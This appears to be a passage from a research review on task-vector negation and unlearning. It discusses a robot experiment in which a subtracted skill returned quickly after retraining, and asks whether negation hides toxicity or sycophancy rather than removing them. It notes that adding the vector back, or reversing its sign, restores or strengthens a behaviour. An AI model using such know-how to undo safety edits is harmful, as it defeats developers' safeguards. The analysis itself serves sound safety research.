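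The vectors were almost perpendicular, with an average cosine similarity of 0.011, so this measure did not indicate a problem. The similarity was about the same in three other sets of tasks, even though the average success rate on non-targeted skills ranged from 6% to 62% across the four sets. The guarantee in *Task Vector Bases* also requires that fine-tuning changed the model only slightly, which may not have been true here.

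### How quickly does a removed skill return?

If subtraction had erased the drawer skill, the edited model should need about as much training to learn it as a model that never had it. After the researchers retrained both for 250 steps, the edited model opened the drawer in 17 of 20 attempts and the other model in none. They took this as a sign that subtraction had masked the skill rather than deleted it.

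However, the inexperienced model succeeded every time by 500 steps, so the whole difference lies in one short stretch of training, for one skill and one training run. The comparison also favours masking, because the inexperienced model hadn't been trained on any of the ten skills, while the edited model had already practised nine other tasks with the same arm. That experience alone could have helped the edited model learn faster. A better comparison would be the model retrained without the drawer skill, which the researchers used to test for side effects but don't report using here.

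Three rewordings of the drawer instruction worked 80–95% of the time before the edit and all failed after it, so the suppression wasn't tied to one phrase. Anyone who has the task vector can add it back and recover the original model exactly, apart from small rounding errors if the program stores the weights at low precision. Reversing the sign of a task vector or a decoding contrast strengthens the behaviour, so both methods also carry a risk of misuse.

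### Does the same hold for text?

The robot results probably exaggerate how much a similar edit would harm ordinary prose. A robot task succeeds or fails as a whole, and each mistake changes what the camera shows next. If a task takes 100 movements and all must succeed, a 99% success rate per movement gives 37% for the whole task, and 97% gives 5%. A slight loss of precision can therefore look like the loss of a skill. For the same reason, a score of 0% on a targeted skill doesn't prove that subtraction removed much. School mathematics, where Perin and colleagues found the worst damage, is a closer parallel in text.

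The robot test's finding on recovery carries over better to text models. The unlearning benchmarks agree with it, even allowing for lucky guesses, and *Suppression Sticks, Locality Is Fragile* cites several text studies in which a little further training restored abilities that unlearning seemed to have removed. Those studies cover a range of unlearning methods, so they are only indirect evidence about negation.

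Almost all of this evidence concerns facts and skills, while the behaviour developers want to steer away from is often a tendency. Qian and colleagues say their conclusions don't extend to implicit harmful behaviour. For toxicity, removing the ability may not be desirable, since a model that couldn't represent an insult would be useless for moderating comments. Developers need to know how easily a user's prompt, or later fine-tuning on unrelated data, would make the model abusive again.

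None of the toxicity or sycophancy experiments described so far measured this. A fair test would compare how quickly toxicity appears in a negated model and in one that had seen little toxic text, such as the one Welbl and colleagues trained on filtered web pages. If it appeared much faster in the negated model, subtraction would have hidden the tendency without removing it.
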